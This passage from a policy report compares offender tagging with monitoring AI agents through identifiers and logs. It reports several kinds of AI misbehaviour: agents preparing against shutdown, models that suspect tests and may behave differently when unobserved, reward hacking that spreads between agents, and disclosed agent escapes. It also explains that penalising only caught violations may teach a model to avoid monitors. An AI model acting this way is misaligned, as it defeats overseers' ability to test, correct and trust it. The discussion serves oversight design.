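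Tagging may only slightly increase the real risk of being caught. In the scheme for thieves and burglars, police could check whether a tagged person had been near a reported crime, but by the end of 2024 these checks had contributed to only about 240 charges or summonses. If deterrence explains the fall in reoffending there, it probably worked because wearers thought the tag would get them caught. That belief could weaken as people learned how rarely this happened.

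A curfew also takes away opportunities to offend. Someone who must be home from 7pm to 7am can't break into a shop at midnight without also violating the curfew. The police-records study fits this explanation. People on tagged community orders committed 36% fewer thefts than the comparison group, but only 4% fewer drug offences, which are easier to commit at home. The fall in offending was also largest when most people were still wearing their tags.

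This pattern doesn't rule out deterrence, because a tag should deter people most while they are wearing it. To separate deterrence from the effect of a curfew, researchers would need to compare people who had tagged curfews with people who had tags but could go where they liked. The GPS scheme for thieves comes closer to testing a tag without a curfew, and its results suggest that location tracking can also reduce reoffending. But some people on the scheme had curfews, and probation officers could use the location data for supervision, so deterrence is only one possible explanation.

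Tags might also help people develop a routine. A man who has to be home every evening may drink less or see less of the friends he used to steal with. People with tagged curfews completed about 65% of the other requirements in their community orders, such as unpaid work, compared with 54% in the comparison group. The curfew may have made their lives more orderly, or judges may have given tagged curfews to people who were already more organised.

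The best-supported explanation for the Swedish results is that tagging kept people out of prison, but that can't explain a benefit over ordinary probation. There is also little evidence that being tagged deters people from offending afterwards. Rivera notes that Williams and Weatherburn found nothing to suggest that tagging worked by making people expect harsher punishment in future.

### Whether the effect outlasts the tag

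People who had worn a tag appear to have behaved no better once it was gone than people who hadn't worn one. In the year after a community order ended, courts reconvicted 39% of those who had been tagged and 38% of those who hadn't. The small difference could mean that tagging delayed a few crimes, but it could also be an artefact of the data. For people whose only requirement was a tagged curfew, the figures were 43% and 41%.

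The results were more encouraging for suspended sentences. In the year after these ended, 30% of people who had worn tags were reconvicted, compared with 33% of those who hadn't. People with suspended sentences usually wore the tag for longer than people on community orders, which may have given new habits more time to form. But this is a guess, and the two groups also differed in other ways.

Both comparisons may be slightly biased against tagging. The untagged groups committed more crimes during their orders, so more of them may have been in prison during the following year. This would have lowered their reoffending figures for that year, because people in prison could not reoffend in the community.

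Probation staff who worked with alcohol tags told Youle and colleagues that people typically drank less or not at all while wearing one, but that some quickly went back to their old habits once it came off. The benefit of ignition interlocks also disappeared once they were removed. A device with short-lived effects can still be useful, because a tag that prevents a burglary spares the household even if the wearer is no more law-abiding after it comes off.

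The studies that compare tagging with prison are different because they measure most of the benefit after the tag comes off. A man who kept his job while serving a three-month sentence on a tag may still have it a year later. The lasting effect may come from avoiding prison, so it isn't evidence that three months of tracking would permanently change someone who was never going to prison.

### Which comparison fits AI agents

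Suppose a bank already lets customers use AI agents to make payments, and a new law requires each agent to have an identifier. The agents would run with or without the law, so the closest comparison is a tag added to ordinary supervision. The British studies give some reason to expect fewer violations, but many of the people in them also had a curfew, whereas an identifier by itself restricts nothing. A limit on how much an agent could spend overnight would be closer to a curfew, and the identifier would help the bank enforce it.

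Recorded violations might rise after such a law even if agents were behaving better, because the bank could trace more of them. Comparing records from before and after the law would therefore not be enough to judge it. A regulator could learn more by introducing the law for some banks first, as the Ministry of Justice did with police areas, and using the same independent test for violations at every bank.

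Suppose a hospital that has banned agents from its patient records decides to allow those that carry an identifier and keep a full log. This is closer to replacing prison with a tag. The hospital should expect more violations than under the ban, just as Cook County had more new cases among people at home than among people in jail. It would have to decide whether the agents' work was worth the added risk.

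The hospital couldn't expect the later fall in reoffending that researchers found in Argentina and Sweden, because a ban doesn't affect an agent the way prison can affect a person. People in prison can lose their jobs and homes and spend their time among other criminals, which may make them more dangerous when they come out.

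## How monitored people, agents and operators respond

A tag can make a wearer lose his job, or give him a reason to avoid old friends, whether or not it changes how much crime he commits. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from interviews and small surveys. Fitzalan Howard (2018) pooled the research on what tagging is like for wearers in *The experience of electronic monitoring and implications for practice*, but only six studies, from five countries, were good and relevant enough to include.

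### Breaking the rules without committing a crime

A technical violation is a breach of a supervision rule, such as a curfew, that isn't a new crime. Tagging tends to increase the number of recorded violations, because it adds rules about charging the device and not tampering with the strap, and catches more breaches of the existing rules. Suppose a man on a curfew without a tag comes home late ten times in six months, and the police happen to call on one of those nights. They would record one breach. With a tag, all ten would be recorded, even though his behaviour was the same.

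Some of the extra charges against tagged defendants in Cook County were for breaking the programme's own rules. Citizens for Juvenile Justice's *E-Carceration* (2025) describes how such violations arise in Massachusetts, where about 3,800 people wear GPS devices on any given day, including more than 200 children awaiting trial. Wearers must follow a long list of rules, and a flat battery or an accidentally damaged strap can lead to arrest. The group wants courts to tag fewer people, and its interviews are better evidence of how violations happen than of how often. But the JJPAD Board, a state body that advises on juvenile justice, similarly found after more than 70 interviews that Massachusetts courts overused GPS tags and home confinement for young people awaiting trial.

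People have good reasons for some technical violations. A man called Marcus told the charity Nacro that an employer rang him one Friday afternoon to say his new warehouse job would start on Monday at 6am, but his curfew ran until 7am. His probation officer wanted a copy of his rota and a letter from the employer, whose office had closed for the weekend. Marcus went to work anyway, and nobody sent him back to prison. His tag would have recorded only that he left home two hours early. Nacro also knows of women who went back to prison because they broke their tagging conditions while fleeing an abuser.

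More recorded violations don't always lead to more punishment. The GPS scheme for thieves and burglars in England and Wales had no detectable effect on recalls or formal warnings. The response to a violation depends largely on how strictly officials enforce the rules. Wisconsin takes a wearer into custody if it can't resolve an alert, while the police in London now ignore most absences of less than an hour.

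### Work, family and health

Between April and October 2025, Nacro surveyed 57 people it had supported, 45 of whom wore curfew tags. Of those who were working or looking for work, 60% said that monitoring and curfews made it harder to get or keep a job. Of those who had both a curfew and family or caring responsibilities, 52% said the curfew interfered with these responsibilities. Nacro acknowledges that the sample is small and may not be representative. People who had bad experiences with the tag may also have been more likely to reply.

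The curfew probably causes more of these problems than the device does, since having to be home from 7pm to 7am rules out many shifts with or without a tag. One self-employed person had to turn down two months' work worth about £10,000 because probation wouldn't move the curfew to accommodation near the job. A lost job might also lead to more crime. Among people who left prison between July and September 2023, 20.2% of those with a job six weeks after release went on to reoffend, compared with 36.5% of those without one. But people who find work quickly may be less likely to reoffend anyway, so having a job may explain only part of the gap.

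These complaints are compatible with the Swedish finding that tagging helped people stay in work. In Sweden the alternative to tagging was prison, while Nacro's respondents were more likely to compare life on a tag with life without one.

Curfews can separate families too. After prison, a man called Lee lived 80 miles from his home area and an hour and a half by train from his daughter. He couldn't visit her after school and get back for his seven o'clock curfew. He asked for a later one, and says probation refused without giving much of a reason. Relatives who live with a wearer may feel they are serving the sentence as well. The Scottish Government's *Electronic Monitoring in Scotland Working Group Report* cites research in which families described anxiety, and guilt about going out during curfew hours.

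Some of the harm is physical. One person went to hospital to have an alcohol tag cut off because the skin under it was infected. The charity Women in Prison (2026) describes a woman whose feet and ankles swelled after her release, which made the tag much too tight. Probation staff decided to send her back to prison. The charity adds that women facing the loss of their liberty and their probation officers had few ways to challenge the tagging company.

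Strangers who see a tag also learn that the wearer has been in trouble. Lottie, another of Nacro's case studies, wore hers on her wrist because her legs were swollen. Men stared at it or asked what it was, and she hid it under sweatbands and lied to friends about why she wore them. Her base unit kept reporting that she was out when she was in bed. After staff told her the duvet might be blocking the signal, she slept for months with her arm outside the covers. In Massachusetts, Citizens for Juvenile Justice found that young wearers lost friends, mentors and time at school.

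Other people told Nacro that they were too anxious to leave the house, in case a fault or a late bus sent them back to prison. The risk may be smaller than they think, since most breach packs in England and Wales have no recorded outcome. But wearers can't know the odds in their own case, and they could lose their home if they are recalled. Those who try hardest to obey may well be the most afraid of recall.

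### Why some wearers want the tag

In Nacro's survey, 20 people (38% of those who answered) said tagging had helped them stay on track or make better decisions, 19 said it hadn't and 14 were unsure. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share who found it helpful could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to a half. Nacro (2025) had earlier given a House of Lords committee a figure of 43%, based on the 48 replies it had by July.

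A tag can help by giving the wearer an excuse to refuse crime. A wearer whose friend suggests a burglary can say that the tag would show where he had been, which is easier than saying he has changed. The College of Policing describes a local police scheme, running since June 2020, that aims to help exploited people refuse to commit crimes in this way. Webster reports in *8,000 people on tags* that, in an earlier inspection published in January 2022, some people on probation said monitoring gave them a period of stability and a reason to break with criminal associates.

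Others like being able to prove where they were. One person told Nacro they had asked to stay on the tag after their licence ended, but the rules didn't allow it, and that they went back to crime the day after the tag came off. Nottinghamshire Police has been piloting voluntary GPS tags since 2023. People who volunteer are probably more determined to stop offending than people who have no choice, so a good result in the pilot wouldn't show that compulsory tags work equally well.

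The UK government says that people with alcohol tags stay sober on 97% of the days they wear them. Someone who drank only on Fridays and Saturdays would be sober on 71% of days without a tag, so the 97% is less impressive than it sounds. The tag's effect is the difference between 97% and the share of days the same people would have been sober without it.

In practice, nobody watches wearers constantly, although one quoted in the same press release felt that "someone was watching me every second of the day". The earlier inspection found that some probation staff had waited up to three days for location data, even in cases with a high risk of serious harm.

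For some people, neither the feeling of being watched nor the penalty for removing the monitor is enough of a deterrent. *Who's Watching?* (Holden, 2026) describes an Arizona man accused of murder in a case with an eight-year-old victim. He cut off his GPS monitor and was still on the run four years later. The punishment for cutting the strap adds little to the decades in prison he may face if he stays. One case can't show how common this is, though, and in Cook County tagged defendants missed fewer court dates than those judges released without a tag.

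The Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026) records that experts at a UK government meeting in October 2024 thought the evidence was mixed on whether such technology changes offenders' behaviour. The Ministry of Justice published more favourable evaluations in 2025, so the experts might be more positive now. They also thought that results depended more on the setting than on what the device could do, and pointed to Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands, which use technology mainly to support trained staff. Lee's story fits this view, because a probation officer with the authority to move his curfew by two hours could have changed how the same tag affected his family.

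### Whether a penalty could deter an AI agent

A penalty deters people only if they know they might be caught, care about the consequences and can change what they do. Tag wearers usually meet all three conditions, although the man in Arizona evidently didn't care enough about the consequences, but it is much less clear that an AI agent meets them.

An agent can know that it is being observed, because its operator can say so in its instructions. It has no job or family to lose, so the obvious penalty is shutdown. Some of OpenAI's agents prepared for a shutdown by trying to preserve information, but deterrence would require them to avoid conduct that might lead to one.

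Learning from punishment is also harder for an agent. A burglar who goes back to prison remembers it when he comes out, but if an operator stops an agent and starts a new one from the same model, the new agent usually knows nothing about what happened to the old one. The operator could leave it a note, or the developer could retrain the model. Retraining may well improve the model's behaviour, but if the developer penalises only the violations that a monitor catches, the model may learn to avoid the monitor instead.

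Restrictions on an AI agent can work regardless of how it responds to monitoring. A curfew stops an offender from burgling shops at midnight only if he obeys it, but a bank can refuse an agent's payment whether or not the agent tries to comply.

### Models that suspect a test

An offender knows when his tag will come off, but an AI model has to guess whether anyone is checking its behaviour. Recent models often guess that they are in a test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases during alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this suspicion makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

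A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. A suspicious model might also behave just as well when nobody is watching. But a test can't easily show this if the model is suspicious nearly every time.

A hypothetical example shows how far a test could mislead. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects it is being tested and in 5% when it doesn't. It suspects this in 96% of tests, but in only 20% of its ordinary work.

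violations in tests = 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5% ≈ 0.3%

violations at work = 0.20 × 0.1% + 0.80 × 5% ≈ 4%

The tests would understate the problem by a factor of almost 14. The size of this error depends on how much the model's suspicion differs between tests and ordinary work. If it were equally suspicious in both, the two rates would match. Developers therefore need to measure suspicion in real use as well.

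Testers could count only the cases where the model seemed unsuspecting. In this example, 1,000 tests would produce 40 such cases, with about two violations among them, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The model might also have suspicions that it didn't express. Building tests from records of real tasks should help, as should checking a random sample of the agent's ordinary work.

Monitoring an AI agent has one advantage over tagging an offender, which is that the operator can keep logging the agent's actions for as long as it runs. The benefits of an alcohol tag can fade quickly after it comes off, and a court can't make someone wear one forever. If agents do behave better when they think someone is checking, the operator never has to give them a reason to think the checking has stopped.

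### Cheating that spreads between agents

Wearers said the tag helped them get away from friends who committed crimes. AI agents often work in teams and seem very easily led. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using six leading models. Reward hacking means earning credit for a task by cheating, for example by altering the test used to grade the work. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to report only striking results.

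Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Seeing the cheat rejected did little to deter them, which suggests that agents learned little from each other's punishments. The cheating also carried over to new tasks.

Perhaps the teammate's attempt showed the other agents that cheating was an option, and they still knew this after it was rejected. Rejection is also a mild penalty, because an agent whose cheat fails may lose only a little time. The experiments therefore don't rule out that a heavier penalty would deter the other agents, but they suggest that an operator shouldn't expect one agent's failure to deter them.

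In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This could help investigators decide which alerts to read first. If a detector catches 99% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest agents, an alert has about a two-thirds chance of being real when the agent has no cheating neighbour, and about a 99% chance when it has one. After confirming a violation, an operator should check that agent's teammates next, and keep its work away from other agents until someone has reviewed it.

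The results of Vaid's experiments are a reason not to judge an agent only by tests in which it works alone. But cheating on a task is much less serious than stealing customer data, and teams of agents in ordinary businesses may behave differently from those in the experiments.

### What operators might do

An operator fits the usual account of deterrence much better than an agent does. It can read the law, it doesn't want to pay a fine, and it can change how it runs its agents. That doesn't mean it will choose to comply. Suppose registering and monitoring its agents would cost a firm £20,000 a year, and the fine for failing to do so is £200,000. If the firm cares only about money, it will comply when

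chance of being caught × £200,000 > £20,000

which means a chance of more than 10% a year. If the chance is only 1%, the fine would have to exceed £2 million, and a small firm couldn't pay that. A regulator might therefore achieve more by getting better at finding unregistered agents than by raising the fine. Many firms would obey anyway, out of principle or because their customers expected it.

No study seems to have examined how operators respond to compulsory registration yet, so the closest evidence comes from other rules. Some large companies will identify their agents without the threat of a fine, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT agent, but they may get better treatment from websites in return. An operator whose agents send spam would gain nothing by identifying them.

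Evasion is well documented in the chip trade, but chip smugglers stood to make a lot of money. The idea that operators would hide agents on a similar scale is a guess. Many unregistered agents might simply belong to people who had never heard of the rule.

Companies may also move their computing to avoid a restriction, as Chinese AI companies did when they used chips in overseas data centres to get around US export controls. Moving servers would help less against a law that applied to anyone serving customers in a country, wherever the servers were. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach.

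Operators might give up useful work to avoid reporting it. This is conjecture, but the wearers who stopped leaving the house make it plausible. For example, a hospital that had to report every mistake made by an agent checking prescriptions might go back to using tired doctors, whose mistakes it doesn't have to report. Reported errors would then fall to zero, but patients would be less safe.

Operators might also stop looking for problems. OpenAI and Anthropic may face formal EU investigations after disclosing their agents' escapes. Another company could conclude that it is safer not to know, although there is no evidence that any has. Regulators could reduce this temptation by treating operators that report their own incidents more leniently than those that conceal them. Similarly, the US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an accidental violation within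 ten days.

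## How tagging spread to new groups and new uses

Scope creep is the spread of a tracking system to people, purposes or data uses that its founders did not set it up for. A court might extend tagging to a new group, such as drinkers as well as burglars. It might also tag people in less serious cases, whom it would once have released on ordinary bail, which criminologists call net-widening. Police might later put the data to a new use by searching tagged people's recorded movements for a burglary suspect. Tagging has spread in all three ways, and a rule against one may not prevent the others.

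### Thieves, drinkers and migrants

In September 2021 the UK government promised to raise the number of people tagged in England and Wales from about 13,500 to 25,000 by 2025, and it succeeded. The National Audit Office gives totals of about 13,400 in January 2021, 25,500 in June 2025 and 28,700 in March 2026, but the definition changed in 2025, so the first figure is hard to compare with the others.

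Everyone who wore a tag counted equally toward the ministry's target of 25,000, whether or not they posed any danger or would otherwise have been in prison.

| Date | Extension of tagging |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | People on immigration bail begin to move from curfew tags to GPS |
| March 2021 | Courts across England and Wales can tag drinkers serving community sentences |
| April 2021 | Compulsory GPS tags for some thieves, burglars and robbers leaving prison |
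| August 2021 | New powers to tag people on immigration bail in England |
| November 2021 | Alcohol tags for prison leavers in Wales, and from June 2022 in England |
| August 2022 | A pilot lets probation staff add a tag after someone has left prison |
| August 2023 | Tags for prison leavers in the Midlands who might commit domestic abuse |
| July 2025 | Courts can tag people under new domestic abuse protection orders |
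| September 2026 | A presumption that people released early under new rules will wear a tag |

The protection orders can apply to people never convicted of abuse. The legal charity Public Law Project (2022) points out that immigration tagging also became more intrusive for people who were already tagged when GPS tags replaced their curfew tags.

Several of these schemes grew before anyone knew whether they worked. The ministry planned to extend the domestic abuse scheme nationwide from September 2026, while its evaluation was still under way. In summer 2022 the Home Office began a GPS pilot for asylum seekers on bail. Roger Grimshaw of the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, a charity, told a parliamentary inquiry that the pilot did not improve compliance or stop people absconding (Grimshaw, in *Electronic Monitoring Investigation*).

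But growth can stop or reverse. The number of people with immigration tags fell from 4,552 at the end of 2025 to 4,041 in September 2026. In Massachusetts, Citizens for Juvenile Justice found that GPS tagging reached record levels between 2019 and 2022 and then declined slightly.

The next increase in England and Wales could be larger than the last. In September 2025 the ministry estimated that changes to sentencing and bail could mean tagging up to 22,000 more people a year from 2027. The number wearing a tag on any one day would rise by much less, because many of these people would be tagged for only a few weeks.

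### How to tell whether tags replace prison

Net-widening is hard to measure because it depends on what a court would have done without tags. The simplest method is to see whether prison numbers fall as tagging rises. Grimshaw notes that in England and Wales the remand population (people in prison before trial or sentence) reached a record level despite efforts to use tags and other alternatives. But a growing court backlog would have pushed that number up anyway, and it might have risen further without tags.

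Researchers can also look at how courts treated similar people before tags were available, or compare judges who often use tags with judges who rarely do. If the judges who tag more people also jail fewer, tags are replacing jail. If they jail as many and release fewer without conditions, tags are widening the net. Cook County's irregular rota of judges would suit such a comparison.

In their Florida research, Bales and colleagues estimated that about one in three tagged offenders would have gone to prison if tags hadn't existed, and that the rest would have had lighter supervision. That is substantial net-widening, but the share who would have gone to prison is still well above the one in 11 needed to cover the direct cost of tagging in England and Wales.

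Weisburd (2022) studied almost 250 public records on ankle monitoring in the US and argues in *Punitive Surveillance* that there is no empirical evidence that courts consistently use tags in place of prison. She writes that courts usually impose them on top of probation or parole, so a day on a tag almost never replaces a day in a cell. She cites an estimate that about 131,000 people in the US wore monitors in 2015, up 140% in ten years. The Florida estimate is compatible with her argument, because tags that replace prison a third of the time don't do so consistently.

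Tags can also increase the use of prison when people break the rules. Grimshaw gives a recall rate of almost 20% for home detention curfew. If 1,000 people each wore a tag for 90 days and 20% of them went back to prison for 56 days, those 200 people would spend a total of 11,200 days in prison.

prison days added by recalls = 1,000 × 20% × 56 = 11,200

If all 1,000 would otherwise have spent those 90 days in prison, tagging saves 90,000 prison days and the recalls add back only an eighth of them. If fewer than about 125 would have been in prison, the recalls add more prison days than tagging saves. This calculation is pessimistic because it attributes every recall to tagging, when people under ordinary supervision also go back to prison.

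Whether tags replace prison seems to depend heavily on how the law introduces them. Grimshaw cites comparative research by the German criminologist Frieder Dünkel, who found that tags replace prison only where governments explicitly require it. Sweden's 1997 reform did this by limiting tags to people already sentenced to prison, so a judge could not tag a minor offender without first imposing a prison sentence.

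### The 2026 bail rules

For most adults in England and Wales, a court can tag someone on bail only if it would otherwise refuse bail. This rule guards against net-widening. On 22 March 2026, section 44 of the Sentencing Act 2026 relaxed the rule for adults who have a real prospect of a suspended sentence and no real prospect of going straight to prison.

The court can now tag such a person if it has substantial grounds to believe that without a tag he would miss his hearing, commit a crime or interfere with witnesses. The conditions are stricter when all the charges are minor and only magistrates can hear them, and the court then generally needs some history of trouble, such as an earlier failure to turn up or an arrest for breaking his current bail.

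The Ministry of Justice's *Circular No. 2026/01* (2026) explains the change. The same Act made it harder to hold people in prison before trial if they were unlikely to get a prison sentence, so more of them would get bail. Under the old rule, courts could have tagged very few of these people.

For this group, section 44 can only increase the number of people eligible for a tag, because it keeps the old test and adds other ways to qualify. Barristers at 25 Bedford Row, a London chambers, describe the section as a "presumption against" tagging. This matches its wording, which forbids a tag unless one of the conditions applies, but the old rule also forbade tags unless its test was met.

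Whether tagging people on bail widens the net depends on what would have happened to them without the tag. Before March, a court might have kept one woman in prison until her trial and given another, facing the same fraud charge, ordinary bail. If both now go home with a tag, the first is better off and the second is worse off. Official figures would record both as new bail tags, so a reader could not tell which tag had replaced prison.

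The ministry had expected about 8,000 more bail cases a year, partly because of the backlog in the courts. So far there is no sign of that increase. The number of people on court bail with a tag fell from 9,674 in March to 9,060 in September, though the removal of expired orders in June may account for some of the fall.

### The case for growth

Many of the new tags for prison leavers seem to replace time in prison. Under the rules that took effect in September 2026, many prisoners can leave after a third of their sentence and wear a tag until the 40% point. Someone with a three-year sentence would leave after a year and wear the tag for about ten weeks. Previously, many such prisoners stayed in prison until the 40% point, so the tag covers the weeks they would have spent there.

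That is close to the day-for-day exchange that Weisburd says almost never happens. The ministry also excludes anyone who would spend fewer than 30 days on the tag. The gap between a third and 40% is one-fifteenth of a sentence, so this rule should exempt most people serving less than about 15 months.

The ministry expected to tag 22,000 extra people each year, about 13,000 of whom would be leaving prison. If most of them get out earlier because tags exist, people who care about liberty should welcome the expansion. But prisons were so full that the government might have had to release them early even without tags. In that case the tag is an extra restriction, and its main purpose may be to make early release acceptable to voters.

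Critics suspect that officials will use tags by default. In the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Probation "being set up to fail" by government electronic monitoring plans*, the charity's director, Richard Garside, warned that the government's "go big" approach risked extending punishment to more people instead of reducing imprisonment. A minister had said that the vast majority of prison leavers would wear tags, and one member of the House of Lords feared that probation officers would tag that many because the minister had said so. The member's amendment, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Sentencing Bill Debate* (2025), would have required officials to consider whether each tag was necessary and proportionate.

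Net-widening can be justified. The thieves and burglars with compulsory GPS tags would have left prison on the same day without them, so the tags add supervision without shortening their time in prison. This may still be worthwhile, because the evaluation found that reoffending fell. But the ministry should defend such a scheme as extra supervision and not count it as a saving on prisons.

### Matching trails to crime scenes

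Police can also use stored location data from the scheme for thieves to investigate crimes. A mapping tool from the aerospace company Airbus compares the wearers' GPS trails with the times and places of reported thefts, burglaries and robberies. Police in 19 forces can see which tagged people were nearby and which were elsewhere. The prison and probation service is building its own version and plans to offer it to the remaining forces from September 2027.

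The checks have produced few charges, but the National Audit Office reports an estimate that they led to 16,000 fewer arrests by ruling people out. If that is right, the tool's main effect has been to spare tagged people from arrest. For example, police don't need to arrest a known burglar whose tag was across town during a break-in.

The estimate looks high, however. The scheme had 702 people on GPS tags in March 2026. Even if it had averaged 1,000 people over four years, 16,000 avoided arrests would mean four per person per year. Some of the checks may have cleared people the police would never have arrested.

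The tool can also mislead police because it can identify only people who wear tags. A tagged man who happened to walk past a burgled house may become a suspect, while an untagged burglar doesn't show up. Police need other evidence before they treat the tagged man as more than a possible witness.

People on this scheme know from the start that police will check their trails against crimes, so the checks are part of its original purpose. The change of purpose is clearer in immigration cases. Home Office guidance has let officials consult a migrant's GPS trail when judging a claim that deportation would breach his right to family life. A father who wore the tag so that officials could find him might then have to explain why it showed no visit to his children one weekend.

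### What courts and regulators have limited

The leading American case began in 2013, when North Carolina ordered Torrey Grady, who had two convictions for sex offences, to wear a GPS tag for life. In *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that attaching a tracking device to someone's body without consent is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The Court left the state's courts to decide whether this search was reasonable.

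In 2019 the North Carolina Supreme Court ruled that lifetime tagging was an unreasonable search for people like Grady, who had finished their sentences and been tagged automatically because they had reoffended. The state had produced no evidence that its programme prevented crime. But the ruling didn't cover everyone with a lifetime tag, and in 2021 the court upheld lifetime tagging for people convicted of the most serious sexual offences.

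North Carolina also tags people awaiting trial for domestic abuse, stalking and sexual assault, through a GPS programme run by the Criminal Justice Information Network (2025), a state body. By October 2025 the programme had more than 1,300 devices in use each day across 63 of the state's 100 counties, and the network was seeking $4 million more to cover the rest. Grady's victory didn't protect these defendants, because it applied to people who had served their sentences.

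The programme may well protect victims, because it can warn them when a defendant comes near. But it is hard to tell from its own figures whether it has kept to its purpose. The programme records 45% of cases as domestic violence and 40% simply as "court ordered", a label that doesn't show what the defendant was accused of.

Massachusetts courts have looked more closely at what police may do with the data. In *Commonwealth v. Johnson* (2019), police had checked stored GPS data from a man's time on probation, without a warrant, to see whether he had been near several break-ins. The state's highest court allowed the search, holding that tagging him was reasonable given his record and that he could not expect the authorities to ignore where the tag had been when the crimes happened.

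A year later, in *Commonwealth v. Norman*, the same court threw out GPS evidence linking a man to a robbery because the tag he wore while on bail for a drug charge was unlawful. The only lawful reasons for tagging him were to bring him back to court and protect the legal process, and the court saw no sign that the tag would help with either. Both rulings depended largely on whether the original tag was justified, so they offer little protection against new uses of data from a justified tag.

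In the UK the main challenge came from the privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO (2024) ruled that the Home Office's pilot of GPS tracking for asylum seekers had broken data protection law. The department had not properly assessed how far the tracking intruded on people's privacy, or told them clearly what it was collecting and why.

The pilot had covered up to 600 people and ended in December 2023, three months before the ruling. The Home Office kept the location data and could still share it with other organisations. The ICO ordered it to improve its policies and privacy information for that data, and warned that tracking more people on the same basis would be unlawful. *Home Office asylum seeker ankle tag-monitoring pilot 'highly intrusive', watchdog finds* (Trendall, 2024) reports that the department rejected the finding.

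Weisburd thinks American law has a deeper gap, because it places few limits on tagging however judges classify it. A tag imposed as a condition of probation usually needs only to be "reasonably related" to some aim of punishment, and almost any tag passes that test. If a judge instead treats the tag as a regulation to protect the public, the constitutional limits on punishment don't apply. She argues that tagging is a punishment, but concedes that classifying it that way would do little to limit its use.

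The Grady ruling rests on the government attaching something to a person's body, so it would probably not help someone who objects to an identifier on her AI agent. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) is a more useful precedent. The Supreme Court held in that case that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a phone's location from the phone company. An agent's log can reveal at least as much about its user as her phone's location record can.

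### How tracking of AI agents could spread

Suppose a law first requires identifiers for agents that can move large sums of money or control a power station. After a scandal over fake reviews, legislators extend it to agents that post online. A few years later it covers every agent, including those that sort family photographs.

The cost of devices and home visits slows this kind of growth in tagging. Adding a million AI agents to a register might require little more than a software change, so a tracking scheme for agents could spread faster than tagging has, and nobody would have to ask the finance ministry for money.

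A narrow rule may be easy to evade, because fraudsters would quickly move to whatever kind of agent it left out. A wide register therefore isn't necessarily bad, but each extension should have its own justification, because evidence that identifiers help banks catch thieves wouldn't show that photo-sorting agents need them.

Net-widening has a fairly close equivalent for AI agents. Suppose 20 of a country's 100 largest online services ban agents and 80 admit them freely, and a new law makes all 100 admit agents with identifiers and turn away the rest. The identifier would replace a ban at 20 services, where users would gain, and free access at the other 80. A regulator could measure this by recording each service's policy before the law took effect, which is much easier than working out what a judge would have done without tagging.

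New uses of the data are the greater danger. An investigator looking into a fraudulent hotel booking needs to know which agent made it, what instructions the agent had and who its user was. The same kind of records would show that another user had asked her agent to find a divorce lawyer, compare cancer clinics or join a trade union. Such instructions may reveal what a user wants and fears, whereas a tag reveals its wearer's movements.

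Police might ask which agents had searched for a particular address. Tax officials might look for small businesses whose agents sold more than their owners declared. Trade officials could use logs to find out which foreign companies were renting computing power, which they can't learn from the location of chips.

Some of these uses would be worthwhile. Logs could help detect tax evasion, and they could clear an innocent operator, just as GPS data can clear a tagged burglar who was somewhere else when a crime took place. But searching everybody's logs for signs of a crime is very different from checking one suspect's log after a known crime. The thieves in the GPS scheme had all been to prison, while most people whose agents appeared in a general search would have done nothing to attract attention.

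### Whether identifiers can protect privacy

Critics argue that agent identifiers could become a tool of mass control. An organisation that certified agents as safe would need to know each agent's model, stored information and task. For a personal assistant, that could include the user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. Governments already hold some of this information, but it is scattered. An authoritarian government that ran the certification system could collect it all in one place and search it instantly.

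This objection applies more to some designs than others. The instance label that Chan and colleagues proposed would usually leave out the user's identity. A central platform like the one proposed in China would be easier to turn into a surveillance system, even if it held no information about users at first.

One alternative is to require full identifiers only from the agents of businesses and governments. A personal agent would show a user ID and perhaps its model version, and the authorities could learn more only with a court order. This puts the burden on organisations, which have more power and fewer secrets that deserve protection. But a criminal firm could pretend its agents were personal, and a permanent user ID would still let websites match their records on the same person.

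Cryptography can deal with the second problem. A woman might prove her identity once to her bank, which would issue a credential to her agent. It would then work roughly as follows:

1. The agent visits a pharmacy's website and proves that it holds a valid credential, without revealing whose.
2. It gives the pharmacy a code name that it uses nowhere else, so the pharmacy can recognise it next time.
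3. It gives a travel site a different code name, and the two sites can't match them.
4. If the agent commits fraud, the pharmacy sends a sealed part of the credential to a court, which can order the bank to open it.

In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which use similar methods to let someone prove online that she is a real person without revealing who she is. In principle, an agent acting for her could use such a credential too.

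These designs protect users against curious websites better than against governments. The pharmacy may still learn her name from the delivery address. The mathematics also doesn't determine when a court should open the sealed part. Legislators could start with fraud, then add tax debts and later immigration offences, without anyone changing the code. Splitting the key between the bank and an independent body would make secret misuse harder, but a legislature could still order both to cooperate.

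### Safeguards and their record in tagging

Germany has some of the strictest rules on tagging data. Grimshaw explains that they limit how long the authorities can keep GPS records and what they can use them for. The authorities must generally delete the records within two months, with exceptions for purposes such as prosecuting serious crimes. A deletion rule has an advantage over a promise to use data properly, because a future government can't search records that no longer exist.

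Deleting data can also hurt the person it describes. Michael Matthews, the Cook County man who went back to jail because of a faulty tag, couldn't disprove some of the allegations because his own camera had erased the footage. It might be sensible for operators of AI agents to keep full logs under their own control for a fixed period, and to give a regulator only the parts that concern a reported incident. If nobody reported an incident within that period, the operators would delete the logs.

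Purpose limits on tracking work best when breaking them carries a penalty. In the Norman case, prosecutors lost their evidence, which gives Massachusetts judges and police a reason to think about what each bail tag is for. The Home Office received an enforcement notice for explaining its pilot poorly, but it kept the data. A law on agents could make evidence from a forbidden search of their logs inadmissible and give the affected users a right to compensation.

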